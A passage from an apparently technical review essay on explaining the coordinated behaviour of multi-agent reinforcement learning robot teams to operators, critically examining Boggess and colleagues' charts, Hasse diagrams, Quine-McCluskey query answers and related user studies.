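Suppose the rescue team handles the victim before the obstacle in 60% of runs and the obstacle before the victim in the other 40%. If the features record who completed each task but not the order, both sequences lead to the same joint state. Suppose that after the first sequence one of the two ground robots always fights the fire, each equally often, and that after the second the aerial robot always does. From the shared state, the aerial robot then goes to the fire with probability 0.4 and each ground robot with probability 0.3. The most probable path is victim, obstacle, aerial robot to the fire, at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24,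 although the team never follows it. This error resembles that of side-by-side plans, but it joins parts of different runs across time instead of across agents.

Small samples make the estimates even less reliable. Boggess and colleagues evaluated each policy for at most 10,000 steps. If these are steps of the whole team, the team made each of the 5,841 transitions in the foraging graph fewer than two times on average. A joint state that the team visited only once has a single outgoing transition, whose estimated probability is 1.

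Choosing the most probable path can make an odd run look typical. For example, 100 runs might include 99 that pass through the same eight states and split evenly between two continuations at each. The most likely path among those 99 has a probability of 0.99 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. If the remaining run entered states at the start that no other run visited, its estimated probability would be 1%, and the algorithm would choose it. In their 2023 paper, Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that the sampled graph may not contain everything the policy can do, and they collect extra runs from states with few samples.

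Even with unlimited samples, the chart could not show how often the team fails. The algorithm looks for a path that ends with all tasks completed, so a team that fails nine times out of ten would still get a chart of a successful mission. Participants in the user study nevertheless rated the charts close to 4 out of 5 ("agree") on whether they let them know how reliable the team was.

Finding failures requires a separate search. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for starting situations in which agents trained on a shared reward disagree about the total reward they expect. If one agent expects 100 and another expects 20, they may be about to miscoordinate. In most of the configurations Gross and colleagues tried, running only the cases with a large disagreement exposed more failures than random or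 genetic search alone. The check covers only the start of an episode, so it misses later disagreements, and it needs access to each agent's reward estimates. An operator could still learn more from seeing a few such failures alongside a typical run than from the typical run alone.

### What the method needs from people and from the agents

Someone has to choose the features, and the chart can show only tasks that have a completion feature. According to the instructions for the 2023 code, *Explainable MARL For Temporal Queries*, users define any new rules for converting low-level states into high-level ones themselves.

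If the features record only which agents have completed which tasks, each path produces a different chart once the designer removes the loops and merges different actions that have the same result. Adding detection features helps answer operators' questions, but it splits the runs that produce the same chart into many paths. A designer might therefore want one graph for the chart and a more detailed one for questions.

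The method also needs a record of all agents' states at every step. The 2022 paper assumes one policy for the whole team, but its experiments used Shared Experience Actor-Critic, a training method that Boggess and colleagues later classified as producing agents that act on local observations. This suggests that, in practice, having a synchronized record of the whole team matters more than who makes the decisions. A simulator that moves all agents at once produces this record automatically. For robots in the field without a common clock, someone must establish which states occurred at the same time before the method can count joint states.

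## How can coordination be summarised when each agent decides for itself?

Robots without a common clock can still report their own completed tasks in order. Suppose four robots finish a mission in which they put out a fire, remove an obstacle, rescue a victim and check some stairs, and each sends back a log:

| Robot | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fire | victim |
| 2 | obstacle | victim |
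| 3 | obstacle | stairs |
| 4 | stairs | |

Robot 2's log shows that it dealt with the obstacle before the victim. But no robot dealt with both the fire and the obstacle, so the logs don't show which of those came first. The method for centralised teams can't leave their order unspecified, because it follows one path through joint states, and each joint state specifies what every robot has done by that moment. For decentralised teams, Boggess and colleagues propose a diagram that contains only the orderings the logs support.

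The idea goes back to Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). Lamport took it from special relativity, in which two observers can disagree about which of two events happened first. They must agree only on a partial order, in which one event precedes another if the first can causally affect the second. Events on a network of computers have a similar partial order. Two events on the same computer have an order, and a computer must send a message before another can receive it. If no chain of such links connects two events, neither counts as earlier.

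A partial order puts some tasks before others and leaves some pairs with no fixed order. One can think of it as shorthand for every complete sequence that respects those orderings. *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning* calls each such sequence a linearization. A Hasse diagram draws a partial order with as few lines as possible. If A comes before B and B before C, the diagram has no line from A to C, because the other two lines imply it.

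### Building the diagram from four logs

Boggess and colleagues' algorithm builds a diagram from the robots' task logs. It creates an empty start node, then takes the robots one at a time and goes through each log from the first task to the last. If the diagram already has a node for a task, the algorithm adds the robot to that node. Otherwise, it creates a node with the robot's number on it. It draws an arrow from the start node to the robot's first task. For each later task, it draws an arrow from the robot's previous task, unless that arrow already exists.

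With the four logs above, the diagram grows like this:

| After robot | Nodes, with the robots on each | New arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fire (1), victim (1) | start → fire, fire → victim |
| 2 | fire (1), victim (1, 2), obstacle (2) | start → obstacle, obstacle → victim |
| 3 | fire (1), victim (1, 2), obstacle (2, 3), stairs (3) | obstacle → stairs |
| 4 | fire (1), victim (1, 2), obstacle (2, 3), stairs (3, 4) | start → stairs |

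Lines 16 to 18 then delete every arrow whose two ends are also connected by a longer route. This removes only the arrow from the start to the stairs, because start → obstacle → stairs also connects them. Line 19 returns the finished diagram, which has five nodes and five arrows.

The shared nodes connect the robots. Robot 3 removed the obstacle and then checked the stairs with robot 4, so the diagram shows that robot 4's only task came after the removal, in which robot 4 had no part. Robot 4's log can't show this order because it records only the stairs check.

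Four tasks make six pairs. The diagram orders three of them, putting the fire and the obstacle before the victim, and the obstacle before the stairs. The other three pairs are unordered: fire and obstacle, fire and stairs, and victim and stairs. In *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning*, Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026) measure a plan's flexibility by its share of unordered pairs, which they call flex. Here flex is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

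Of the 24 possible sequences of four tasks, five fit the diagram:

- fire, obstacle, victim, stairs
- fire, obstacle, stairs, victim
- obstacle, fire, victim, stairs
- obstacle, fire, stairs, victim
- obstacle, stairs, fire, victim

The stairs come before the victim in three of the five sequences, but that doesn't mean there is a 60% chance that the robots checked the stairs first. The mission happened in only one way, and there is no evidence in the logs that the five sequences are equally likely.

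### What the guarantee covers

Boggess and colleagues prove that a diagram built in this way from one episode is "correct" and "complete" in narrow senses. For any path ρ that follows the arrows from the start, ρⁱ is the tasks on it that robot i did. The diagram is correct if, for every path and every robot, ρⁱ is either empty or in the same order as robot i's log. It is complete if every robot has some path for which ρⁱ is its whole log. In the example, the path start → obstacle → stairs contains the whole logs of robots 3 and 4 but only the obstacle from robot 2's log, which correctness allows.

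The proof of correctness relies on each arrow between two tasks coming from a robot that finished the first before the second. If partners always finish a shared task at the same moment, this ordering carries over from one robot to the next along a path, so no path can reverse the order of tasks in any robot's log. Completeness follows because the algorithm connects every pair of consecutive tasks in each log and later deletes an arrow only if another path joins the same two nodes.

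The result depends on the paper's stated assumption that partners finish a shared task together. If robot 3 clears its share of the obstacle and goes to the stairs while robot 2 is still clearing rubble, the diagram would wrongly show the obstacle gone before anyone had checked the stairs. Two partners might even log two shared tasks in opposite orders, and the arrows would then form a loop instead of an ordering.

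Each task must also occur only once, because line 6 looks tasks up by name. If robot 1 put out the fire, rescued the victim and then had to put out the fire again, the arrows would run from fire to victim and back. Robots that did separate tasks with the same name would also look like partners, as in the charts for centralised teams. Giving every task its own name solves both problems, but robots that each observe only their own part of a task then need a way to agree on its name.

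A weakness of the theorem is that its two conditions don't require the diagram to show any cooperation. If the four logs were drawn as four separate chains from a common start, with robot 1's "victim" and robot 2's "victim" as different nodes, every path would match one robot's log exactly. The diagram would be correct and complete as the paper defines those terms, but it would only show separate views. Lines 6 and 7 give the operator information about teamwork by putting partners on the same node, and the accuracy of that information depends on the names in the logs.

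The logs also record only finished tasks, so the diagram omits any robot that breaks down before completing one and any task at which the whole team failed. An operator would probably want to hear about these failures first.

For large teams, Boggess and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm only the logs of the robots that interest the user, but this can create errors. If the user leaves out robot 3, the diagram shows robot 2 removing the obstacle alone and robot 4 checking the stairs alone, with no order between the two tasks. Building the diagram from all the logs and then hiding parts of it would be safer.

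### Why an arrow does not mean "must"

According to the paper, an arrow between two tasks indicates that the first must precede the second, but the logs show only that it did so in that episode. The difference matters for the three-robot rescue team. In its most likely run, the aerial robot logs the victim and then the fire, ground robot 1 logs the obstacle, and ground robot 2 logs the victim and then the obstacle. From these logs, the algorithm draws arrows from the start to the victim and from the victim to both the fire and the obstacle. It draws no arrow between the obstacle and the fire.

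The operator needs to know that the obstacle must be dealt with before the fire, but the diagram leaves those two tasks unordered because no robot did both. It does show the victim before the obstacle, though the team only happened to do them in that order. An operator who took the missing arrow to mean that the fire and the obstacle could be handled in either order could send the aerial robot to a fire it can't reach. The chart for centralised teams at least puts the obstacle in an earlier column than the fire.

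The diagram can connect two agents only if they share a task or are linked by a chain of teammates who share tasks. It will therefore miss cases where one agent's work makes another's possible but the two are not linked in this way. One of the paper's four test environments is about this kind of help, with agents opening doors so that others can get through. If opening a door and going through it are separate tasks for separate agents, the diagram may not show which comes first.

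Research on automated planning has a stricter standard for keeping an ordering. Islam and colleagues list three reasons why one task may have to precede another:

- The first task produces something that the second needs, as removing the obstacle opens the way to the fire.
- The first task needs something that the second destroys.
- The first task destroys something that the second restores for a later task.

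For the rescue team, this test would delete both arrows that start at the victim and add one from the obstacle to the fire, raising the share of unordered pairs from one third to two thirds. But someone would first have to write down what each task needs and changes, and a policy learned from rewards doesn't include that information.

Even two tasks with no such rule between them may not be safe to run at the same time. The rescue needs one ground robot and the obstacle task needs both ground robots, so the team can do the two tasks in either order but not at once. Bäckström (2011) makes the same point in *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* with a factory that assembles toy cars. The factory can fit the top or the wheels first, but the chassis can't be at both workstations at the same time.

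The toy factory also illustrates how much time can be lost by treating a recorded order as a rule. The original plan fits the wheels before the top and takes 29 units of time if the factory does everything in sequence. Removing the unnecessary orderings lets some steps overlap and reduces the time to 25. Fitting the top first reduces it to 16. A log of the original plan would not show that this swap is possible, so an operator who read the log as a list of rules would have no reason to try it.

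### Using a clock instead

Some of the missing orderings are easy to recover if the robots have reasonably good clocks. If no two clocks differ by more than a second, and robot 1 logs the fire a full minute before robots 2 and 3 log the obstacle, then the fire came first. Boggess and colleagues' algorithm doesn't use finishing times. It was tested in four grid worlds, and grid-world simulators usually move every agent in the same step, so the full order was probably available. Ignoring it was a reasonable way to imitate robots without clocks, but a designer whose robots have clocks would do better to use them. The extra arrows would still show only what happened in that run.

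*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) relies on a shared clock throughout. It learns typical episodes from a decentralised team's records, divides each into time intervals, and keeps only the actions that at least a set number of agents (two in the tests) take in the same interval. It then merges repeated actions. In a scenario from the video game StarCraft II, the summary describes four tanks backing away, spreading out, advancing and then attacking four enemies one after another, and gives the time steps for each phase.

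This gives an operator the timing that a Hasse diagram lacks, but it only counts the agents taking an action and doesn't name them. It also omits anything one agent does alone, so the summary would leave out a single scout flying ahead of its team.

Wai and colleagues tested their summary by having the agents carry it out as a script. The agents won 93.2% of their battles, against 93.7% with the original policy. When the researchers removed the actions that spread the tanks out, their win rate fell to 19.8%. So the summary contains what the team needs to win this battle. But a fixed script can only do this well if events hardly vary, and Wai and colleagues class the scenario as low in randomness. The script would probably do worse with robots that sometimes arrive late and have to wait for each other.

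They also asked 31 people to watch recorded games with and without the explanations. The median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. None of the six questions tested whether participants had understood what the team was doing, so the ratings are evidence that people liked the explanations, but not that they learned from them.

### One episode against a hundred

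Boggess and colleagues compare the size of their diagrams with that of separate views. For the separate views, they adapted a method for single agents and drew one graph per agent, showing every task sequence that the agent followed in 100 episodes. These are the results for the largest teams, with averages over the 100 episodes for the Hasse diagrams:

| Team | Tasks | Hasse diagram: nodes | Hasse diagram: arrows | Separate graphs: nodes | Separate graphs: arrows |
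|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, 9 robots | 7 | 8 | 7.88 | 534 | 525 |
| Foraging, 9 agents | 9 | 10 | 10.83 | 723 | 714 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots | 19 | 20 | 19 | 1,274 | 1,270 |
| Doors, 7 agents | 6 | 7 | 6 | 265 | 258 |

The diagrams look far more compact, but their node counts follow directly from the algorithm, which makes one node for each completed task and one for the start. Any team that finishes seven tasks gets eight nodes, however complicated its cooperation was. The averages equal the maximum in every row, so the teams finished all their tasks in practically every episode. The experiment therefore does not show what the diagrams look like when a mission goes wrong.

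The bigger problem is that the table compares a diagram of one episode with separate graphs covering 100. The nine-robot rescue team never produced the same diagram twice, so showing all 100 diagrams would take 800 nodes, more than the 534 in the separate graphs. Separate lists for a single episode would also be short. Even if all nine robots had taken part in all seven tasks, their lists would need only 72 nodes, including a start node for each robot.

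The warehouse row has 19 arrows, the fewest that can connect 20 nodes. Four robots that never shared a task would also produce 19 arrows, and in that case the diagram would contain nothing that four separate lists don't.

The rescue team's diagrams also vary too much to use the most frequent one as a forecast, since each occurred only once. Boggess and colleagues note that the 100 diagrams contain only six different numbers of arrows, which they take as a sign of regularity. But an operator learns very little from the number of arrows. If robots 1 and 4 swapped all their tasks in the four-robot example, the partners on two of the three shared tasks would change, but the diagram would still have five arrows.

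A designer could instead count the order of each pair of tasks separately and report, for instance, that the obstacle came before the stairs in all 100 episodes. Orderings that held in every episode are always consistent with each other, but orderings that held in most episodes might not be. Suppose a team does tasks A, B and C in the order ABC in a third of its episodes, BCA in another third and CAB in the rest. Then A usually comes before B, B usually comes before C, and C usually comes before A, but these three orderings cannot all hold in a single episode. Summarising each pair of tasks separately can therefore have the same problem as putting each agent's most likely plan side by side.

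### The summary study

Boggess and colleagues tested their summaries on 20 people from university mailing lists, with an average age of about 23. Each participant used both methods, and the researchers varied which came first. With each method, participants saw two summaries and answered three questions about each. The questions covered whether certain robots can do a task, which robots are most likely to do it, and whether one task must always come before another.

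The separate views were side-by-side graphs, one for each agent, with the agent's most likely task sequence highlighted. For the joint summaries, the researchers converted each Hasse diagram into a table of which agents did which tasks and a list of written rules about task order. Participants saw the three most frequent plans from 100 episodes, each with its observed frequency, and a red border around the most likely one.

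Participants averaged 4.25 out of 6 with the joint summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a statistically significant difference (t(19) = 4.2, p ≤ 0.01). The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly 0.6 to 1.7 questions. This is fairly convincing for a study of 20 people, and it suggests that something about the joint summaries helped.

It is much harder to tell what that was. The joint summaries differed from the separate graphs in at least three ways:

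- They described the whole team's plan instead of each agent's.
- They used tables and sentences instead of graphs.
- They showed three plans instead of every sequence from 100 episodes.

Any of these could have raised the scores. When the likeliest plan has a red border and a table underneath, it should be easy to answer a question about the most likely robots for a task, whether or not joint plans are useful in themselves. The paper gives only total scores, so readers can't tell whether the gain came from questions like this or from those about order. Nobody saw a Hasse diagram, so the study also doesn't show whether operators would understand one.

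A better test would vary content and format independently. Each of four groups would get either joint plans or each agent's separate plan, in either tables or graphs, all based on the same episodes. If participants did better with joint plans in both formats, researchers could credit the information about coordination, but if they did better with tables regardless of content, the benefit would come from the layout.

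The questions about order, such as "Must task 1 always be completed before task 2?", are also a problem because they are about a rule. As the rescue example shows, records of what a team did can't establish a rule. Someone who sees the same order in all three plans can at best say that the summary contains no exception. A correct answer shows that the participant read the display properly, but not that they could predict what would happen if the operator changed the order.

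Participants also rated both methods on seven scales, including understanding, satisfaction and trust. As in the 2022 study of charts, the joint summaries scored significantly higher only for completeness. Even this evidence is weak, because the p-value was about 0.04, and seven independent comparisons would have a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result if the methods were equal. Participants didn't rate their understanding significantly higher with the joint summaries, even though the researchers had just told them their scores, which were better with those summaries. Boggess and colleagues think that familiarity with flowcharts may have helped the separate graphs.

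The paper suggests that people using the separate graphs scored lower because they had to compare graphs to work out who cooperates, which "can be cognitively demanding". This is plausible, but the study didn't measure workload. Its closest measure is response time, which the paper describes as comparable between the two methods, with faster answers from the joint summaries in some cases. If comparing graphs takes a lot of effort, one might expect it to take longer too. But participants who found the graphs too hard may have given up and guessed, which would keep their times short and lower their scores. Because the response times don't settle the question, the study supports the conclusion that people answered more accurately with the joint summaries, but not that they found it less work.

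## How can a system answer an operator's questions about joint behaviour?

A chart of a typical run shows only a small part of what a team can do. An operator who sees something odd will have a more specific question, such as when the aerial robot rescues the victim or why the ground robots are driving past the obstacle. In 2022, Boggess and colleagues answered such questions using the same graph of joint states that they used for their charts. They extended a method that Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah published in 2017 for explaining a single robot.

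### Turning a list of states into a sentence

To answer the question "When does the aerial robot rescue the victim?", the method divides the states in the graph into targets, from which the team carries out the rescue, and non-targets, from which it doesn't. A good answer describes something true of every target and no non-target, in as few words as possible.

Suppose for now that only three facts matter, namely whether the aerial robot (A), ground robot 1 (G1) and ground robot 2 (G2) each detect the victim. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, the targets are 110, 101 and 111. The answer could list them, but with more robots and facts the list would soon be too long to read.

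The Quine-McCluskey algorithm, from the 1950s, shortens it. The algorithm merges any two targets that differ in a single fact, because that fact makes no difference there. Here 110 and 111 merge into 11–, meaning that A and G1 detect the victim and it doesn't matter whether G2 does, and 101 and 111 merge into 1–1. When no more merges are possible, the algorithm keeps the smallest set of patterns that covers every target. The result is (A ∧ G1) ∨ (A ∧ G2), which a template turns into words: the aerial robot rescues the victim when it and ground robot 1 both detect the victim, or when it and ground robot 2 both do.

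In this answer, "when" covers any state in which the team attempted the rescue at least once in the samples. Such a state counts as a target even if the robots usually wait there and attempt the rescue only one time in fifty. An operator should therefore read the answer as a list of situations in which the team can do the rescue, not as a prediction that it will.

### How the partner disappears

When Boggess and colleagues applied the single-robot method to the team without adapting it, their example answer didn't show that the aerial robot needs a ground robot to rescue the victim. According to that answer, the aerial robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim, unless ground robot 1 detects both the fire and the obstacle.

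There are probably two causes. The unadapted method accepts any joint action in which the aerial robot attempts the rescue, so a hopeless attempt made alone also creates a target. The method also considers 18 yes-or-no facts, six for each robot, but the samples contain only 63 combinations of them. If the formula can treat the unseen combinations either way, it only has to separate those 63 states, and a coincidence can do that as well as a real requirement. For example, ground robot 1 may have happened to be somewhere else during most of the rescues.

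Boggess and colleagues address this by filtering by what each task requires. A designer lists the robots and features that matter for each task and the combinations of actions that complete it. For the rescue, the aerial robot must act with either ground robot 1 or ground robot 2. A state counts as a target only if both members of one of these pairs attempt the rescue there. The algorithm also ignores the fire and the obstacle, leaving six facts instead of 18. The answer then names the partners, as in the formula above.

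The filter also saves a lot of time, because the worst-case running time of Quine-McCluskey grows roughly as 3 to the power of the number of facts. For the three-robot team, the "when" answer took 1.2 milliseconds with the filter and 72.4 without it. With four robots, the unfiltered method had not finished after an hour, while the filtered one took 31 milliseconds. The slowest filtered answer, for 19 warehouse robots, took 3.9 seconds.

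The method finds the partner partly because someone has already specified that the rescue needs one. The answer can still show which robots the policy pairs, since a policy that always paired the aerial robot with ground robot 2 would produce an answer without ground robot 1. But the method can't reveal a dependency that the designer didn't think of. If the designer lists only fire features as relevant to the fire, the answer to "When does the aerial robot fight the fire?" will leave out the obstacle that blocks the way, and the operator won't know that anything is missing.

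### "Why not" and "what"

To explain why two ground robots don't remove the obstacle in the present state, the method treats that state as the only target and all the states from which the pair does remove the obstacle as non-targets. Quine-McCluskey then finds a short description that fits the target and none of the non-targets, such as that neither robot detects the obstacle.

A short description may leave out part of the problem, though. If both robots detect the obstacle in every successful state and neither does now, then "ground robot 1 does not detect the obstacle" is enough to distinguish the current state from the successful ones. An operator who read only this might send ground robot 1 to the obstacle and find that nothing happened. The answer in the published example names both robots, but a procedure that looks for the shortest formula doesn't guarantee this.

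"What" questions need no formula. For "What does the aerial robot do when it detects the victim?", the unfiltered method lists every action the robot took in such states, including rescuing the victim, moving and waiting. The filtered method keeps only the actions relevant to the victim and reports the most frequent one, so its answer is that the robot is most likely to rescue the victim.

This is easier to use, but "most likely" can be false. Suppose the aerial robot spends nine steps waiting for its partner for every step it spends on the rescue. If the designer has marked only the rescue as relevant, the answer is still that the robot will most likely rescue the victim. An operator who was given that answer and then saw the robot hovering would conclude that it had broken down.

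### What the 2022 participants could answer

The 116 people who compared charts with animations also answered six questions using filtered explanations and six using unfiltered ones, covering the three kinds of question in two environments. For a "when" question, for example, they read the explanation, looked at a map and decided whether a robot would rescue the victim there. On average, they answered 5.2 of the six questions correctly with filtered explanations and 2.3 with unfiltered ones. They also rated the filtered explanations significantly higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust, whereas charts had been rated higher than animations on only one.

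The reported test again treats every answer as independent, but a gap of 2.9 questions is far too large for this to matter. In the published samples, "when" and "why not" questions have two possible answers and "what" questions have six. If all the questions followed this pattern, someone who guessed every time would average 4 × ½ + 2 × ⅙, or about 2.3 correct answers. The low score therefore suggests that the unfiltered explanations were no better than no explanation.

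The study shows that people can apply a correct rule about cooperation to a new map, but not when the rule omits the partner. It doesn't show how much the answers add for someone who already has a good summary of the team. The researchers also chose the questions, so the study didn't test whether operators would think of the right ones.

### "Must" and "may" without a shared clock

When agents act without a common clock, a system often can't determine what had already happened when a task was done. In 2025, Boggess and colleagues adapted their answers to this case. Their method starts from the Hasse diagrams of many episodes and records a task as uncertain if a diagram gives it no fixed order relative to the task in question. It treats uncertain tasks as completed when it runs the Quine-McCluskey algorithm. The template then uses "must" for certain conditions and "may" for uncertain ones.

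In the four-robot mission described earlier, the obstacle is a certain condition for the stairs, while the fire and the victim are possible conditions because they have no fixed order relative to the stairs.

Like the arrows in the diagrams, these labels reflect the recorded order, not what a task requires. Given only the three-robot team's most likely run, the method would class the victim as a certain condition for the fire and the obstacle as a possible one, when in fact the obstacle is the certain condition and the victim the possible one. More episodes could correct the mistake about the victim if the aerial robot sometimes fought the fire first. The answer would still mention the obstacle, and an operator who read that it "may" need to be removed would have a reason to check.

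The table shows the number of conditions in the "when" answers for the largest team in each environment. For comparison, Boggess and colleagues applied the single-robot method to each agent separately and merged the answers.

| Team | Certain conditions | Possible conditions | Conditions in the merged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, 9 robots, 7 tasks | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Foraging, 9 agents, 9 tasks | 13 | 11 | 104 |
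| Warehouse, 4 robots, 19 tasks | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Doors, 7 agents, 6 tasks | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The warehouse answer fails because it lists 153 conditions that may be necessary and none that definitely are, so it rules out almost nothing. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to the robots acting highly asynchronously. The robots may also have rarely shared a task, which would leave little to link their logs. For a smaller warehouse team with three robots and four tasks, the answer listed only two possible conditions, but again no definite ones. Timestamps would settle much of this uncertainty. Without them, it would be more honest to tell the operator that the logs don't show what the task depends on.

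A different problem with "what" answers is that they don't show how often each task came next. To answer "What do the agents do after task C?", the method collects every task that came directly after C in any episode and reports that these tasks "are completed" next. If D followed C in half of the episodes and E followed it in the other half, the answer is that D and E are completed, even though neither always came next. This happens even when the order within each episode is certain. Counts such as "D came next in 50 of 100 episodes" would avoid the problem.

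Twenty-one people, with an average age of 24, compared the new answers with the merged ones in a mission with four robots and four tasks. They answered two questions of each kind with each method. The new answers led to significantly more correct responses for all three kinds, with effect sizes of 2.16 for "when", 2.96 for "why not" and 2.69 for "what". These figures match the average improvement divided by how much it varied between people, which means nearly everyone improved. Participants also rated the new answers higher on all seven scales and took no longer to respond, even though these answers contained more kinds of information.

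Effects this large are unusual, and the study's design probably helped produce them. One question offered "maybe" as a response, and another asked participants to select every task that could occur next. The merged answers contained no uncertain conditions or tasks, so people who relied on them couldn't tell when "maybe" was right. The study is good evidence that people can read "must" and "may" as intended. It didn't test whether they could use an answer like the one from the large warehouse, or whether they would mistake a "must" that reflects habit for a rule.

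### Why not in this order?

An operator may also question a whole plan. Suppose robots II and III fight a fire, robots I and II remove an obstacle, and finally robots I and III rescue a victim. The operator would prefer that robots I and II clear the obstacle first, then robot I rescue the victim alone, and robots II and III fight the fire last. A method that explains one state at a time can't answer this question. Boggess and colleagues developed a method that handles sequences in 2023.

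The method first translates the proposal into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. If τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ stand for the three steps, each with its robots, the formula is:

P>0 [◇(τ₁ ∧ ◇(τ₂ ∧ ◇τ₃))]

The diamond means "eventually", so the formula is true if there is some chance that the team does τ₁, later τ₂ and later still τ₃. Tasks the operator leaves out may happen at any point. A program called a model checker searches the graph of joint states for a path that satisfies the formula.

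If there is no such path, the samples may simply have missed it. The method therefore runs the policy again from selected states, starting with those that already fulfil most of the proposal and, among these, the ones with the fewest samples. In the experiments it did this ten times, for up to 50 steps each. If the proposal still fails, the method finds the first step that the team never reaches, explains it, repairs it and checks the new sequence. The example goes like this:

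| Sequence checked | Step that fails | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| obstacle (I, II), victim (I), fire (II, III) | obstacle | The team must fight the fire before removing the obstacle |
| fire (II, III), obstacle (I, II), victim (I) | victim | Robot I needs robot III's help |
| fire (II, III), obstacle (I, II), victim (I, III) | none | |

The first explanation comes from the state in which robots I and II have just removed the obstacle. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm finds that robots II and III have also finished the fire task in this state. A robot can complete only one task per step, so robot II must have finished the fire task before it helped remove the obstacle. The second explanation comes in the same way from the state in which robots I and III have rescued the victim.

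This exposes dependencies between agents well, because the operator gets every problem with their plan at once, along with a version that the team can carry out. However, the explanation is worded as a fact about the robots when it actually describes their policy. That the robots "cannot" remove the obstacle first means only that they never did so in the samples. The fire may block the way, or training may have happened to produce this order. An operator who can give direct commands needs to know which.

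A positive answer is also weak evidence of what the team will do. The formula requires only a probability above zero, so a sequence that the team follows once in a thousand runs passes. Boggess and colleagues state that any sequence that passes is possible under the policy, but this holds only if the joint states record everything that affects what the team does next. Otherwise, as with the most probable path, the graph can join the start of one run to the end of another, and a sequence that the team never follows can pass.

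Checking a feasible sequence took between 0.8 and 24.4 seconds. Checking infeasible sequences took longer, from 2.2 seconds for three rescue robots with three tasks to 126.8 seconds for nine agents opening doors. The paper describes these times as "within seconds". They are reasonable for reviewing a plan in advance, but two minutes is a long wait during an emergency.

### The cost of explaining only the first failure

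In the user study, 88 people saw the team's plan, an alternative that the team could not carry out, and an explanation of why. They then judged whether a third plan would work. On average, they answered 3.1 out of 4 questions correctly with the new explanations and 0.6 with a baseline adapted from a single-agent method.

The baseline explained only the first failure. In the example above, participants would have learned that the fire comes before the obstacle, but not that robot I needs help with the victim. The third plan in the sample question put the fire first but still sent robot I to the victim alone, so it would have looked like the solution to anyone who had read only the baseline explanation.

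This may be why the baseline score was low. Participants could choose "yes", "no" or "not sure", so guessing at random would have given about 1.3 correct answers out of 4. Participants seem to have done worse with a partial explanation than they would have with none, although some of the answers counted as wrong may have been sensible "not sure" responses.

Missing later failures can't account for the whole difference, because only two of the four questions involved more than one failure. Participants could have scored 2 on the others alone. They probably lost some of the remaining points because the baseline, as Boggess and colleagues report, didn't always identify which tasks needed several robots. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the baseline. A real operator could fix the first failure and ask again, but participants couldn't, because the researchers had prepared all the questions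 in advance.

### Letting the operator propose an alternative

*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) let participants ask their own questions. Its system explains plans from a conventional planner rather than a learned policy. The planner is given a written description of what each robot can do, how fast it moves, what each task requires and which tasks must come first. It then decides which robot does each task (allocation), when (scheduling) and by what route (motion planning).

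Task assignments, schedules and routes affect one another, so an explanation drawn from only one of them can miss the reason for a choice. When an operator asks why a certain robot isn't assigned to a certain task, the system makes that assignment, has the planner work out a new schedule and routes, and compares the result with the original plan. If the new plan is impossible, the system reports whether a robot lacks an ability, a task comes too early or no route exists. Otherwise it reports what would change, leaving out timing differences below 10%.

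In one example, the operator proposes sending a dump truck instead of an ambulance to clear some debris. The mission would then take 63.4 minutes, up from 45.55. The explanation also lists effects on tasks the operator didn't ask about. One debris task would take 25% less time, and a task at another site would take 45% more. Effects like these are hard to see in separate views.

The explanation's percentages can be misleading. It gives the increase in mission time as 32%, but going from 45.55 to 63.4 minutes is an increase of 39%. The system seems to divide the difference by the average of the two times. By that formula, a task described as taking "154% more time" would take nearly eight times as long.

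The same example shows how an explanation can expose a mistake in the planner's input. The explanation gives the ambulance's speed as 40 metres per second, when the correct figure is 8. An operator who notices this will realise that the planner chose the ambulance for a bad reason.

Schneider and colleagues tested whether people could find such mistakes. Twenty-two participants reviewed six plans for four emergency vehicles with seven tasks. Four of the plans were based on descriptions that each contained five errors. Eleven participants used CE-MRS, and the other 11 used CMAoE, an earlier system that shows in a table how an alternative would change the plan. Participants using CE-MRS corrected 62.7% of the errors and made an average of 1.33 unnecessary corrections. Those using CMAoE corrected 29.5% and made an average of 5.24 unnecessary corrections.

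The advantage came from cases where the robots' abilities or the tasks' requirements were wrong. CE-MRS prints both in its explanations, while the published examples of CMAoE's output show only an error message for such cases. The groups did about equally well when speeds were wrong. The benefit may therefore have come largely from showing the planner's inputs next to the plan, which a designer could do without comparing plans.

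Neither system helped people judge whether a whole plan was right. Before seeing any explanations, the CE-MRS group correctly judged whether a plan contained errors 77.3% of the time, and the CMAoE group did so 69.7% of the time. After making corrections, the groups correctly judged whether any errors remained only 18.2% and 22.7% of the time, respectively. Errors remained in 75% of the CE-MRS scenarios and in all of the CMAoE ones, so in most cases participants must have believed they had fixed everything when they hadn't. For an operator who has to approve a plan, this false confidence could matter more than the number of errors corrected.

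CE-MRS can give reasons that the methods for learned policies can't, because its planner has explicit rules. For example, it can report that a robot didn't go because it lacks a stretcher, whereas a learned policy only shows that the robot never went. However, these reasons are accurate only if the description written for the planner is accurate.

### What a contribution score leaves out

A different line of work gives each agent a score for how much it contributed to the team's result. Most of these methods use the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Let v(S) be the result when only the agents in the group S follow their learned policies, while the others follow some baseline such as acting at random. For a team of n agents, agent i's score is:

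φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all groups S that don't include i.

This is the average amount that agent i adds if the agents join the team one at a time in a random order. Suppose a rescue is worth 1 and requires the aerial robot and at least one of the two ground robots. The three robots can join in six orders. The aerial robot's arrival makes the rescue possible in four of these orders, and each ground robot's arrival does so in one. The scores are therefore ⅔ for the aerial robot and ⅙ for each ground robot.

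An operator can learn from these scores that losing the aerial robot would be worst, but not which robots work with it. In the most likely run, ground robot 2 takes part in the rescue and ground robot 1 doesn't, but both get ⅙ as long as ground robot 1 would step in if ground robot 2 were missing.

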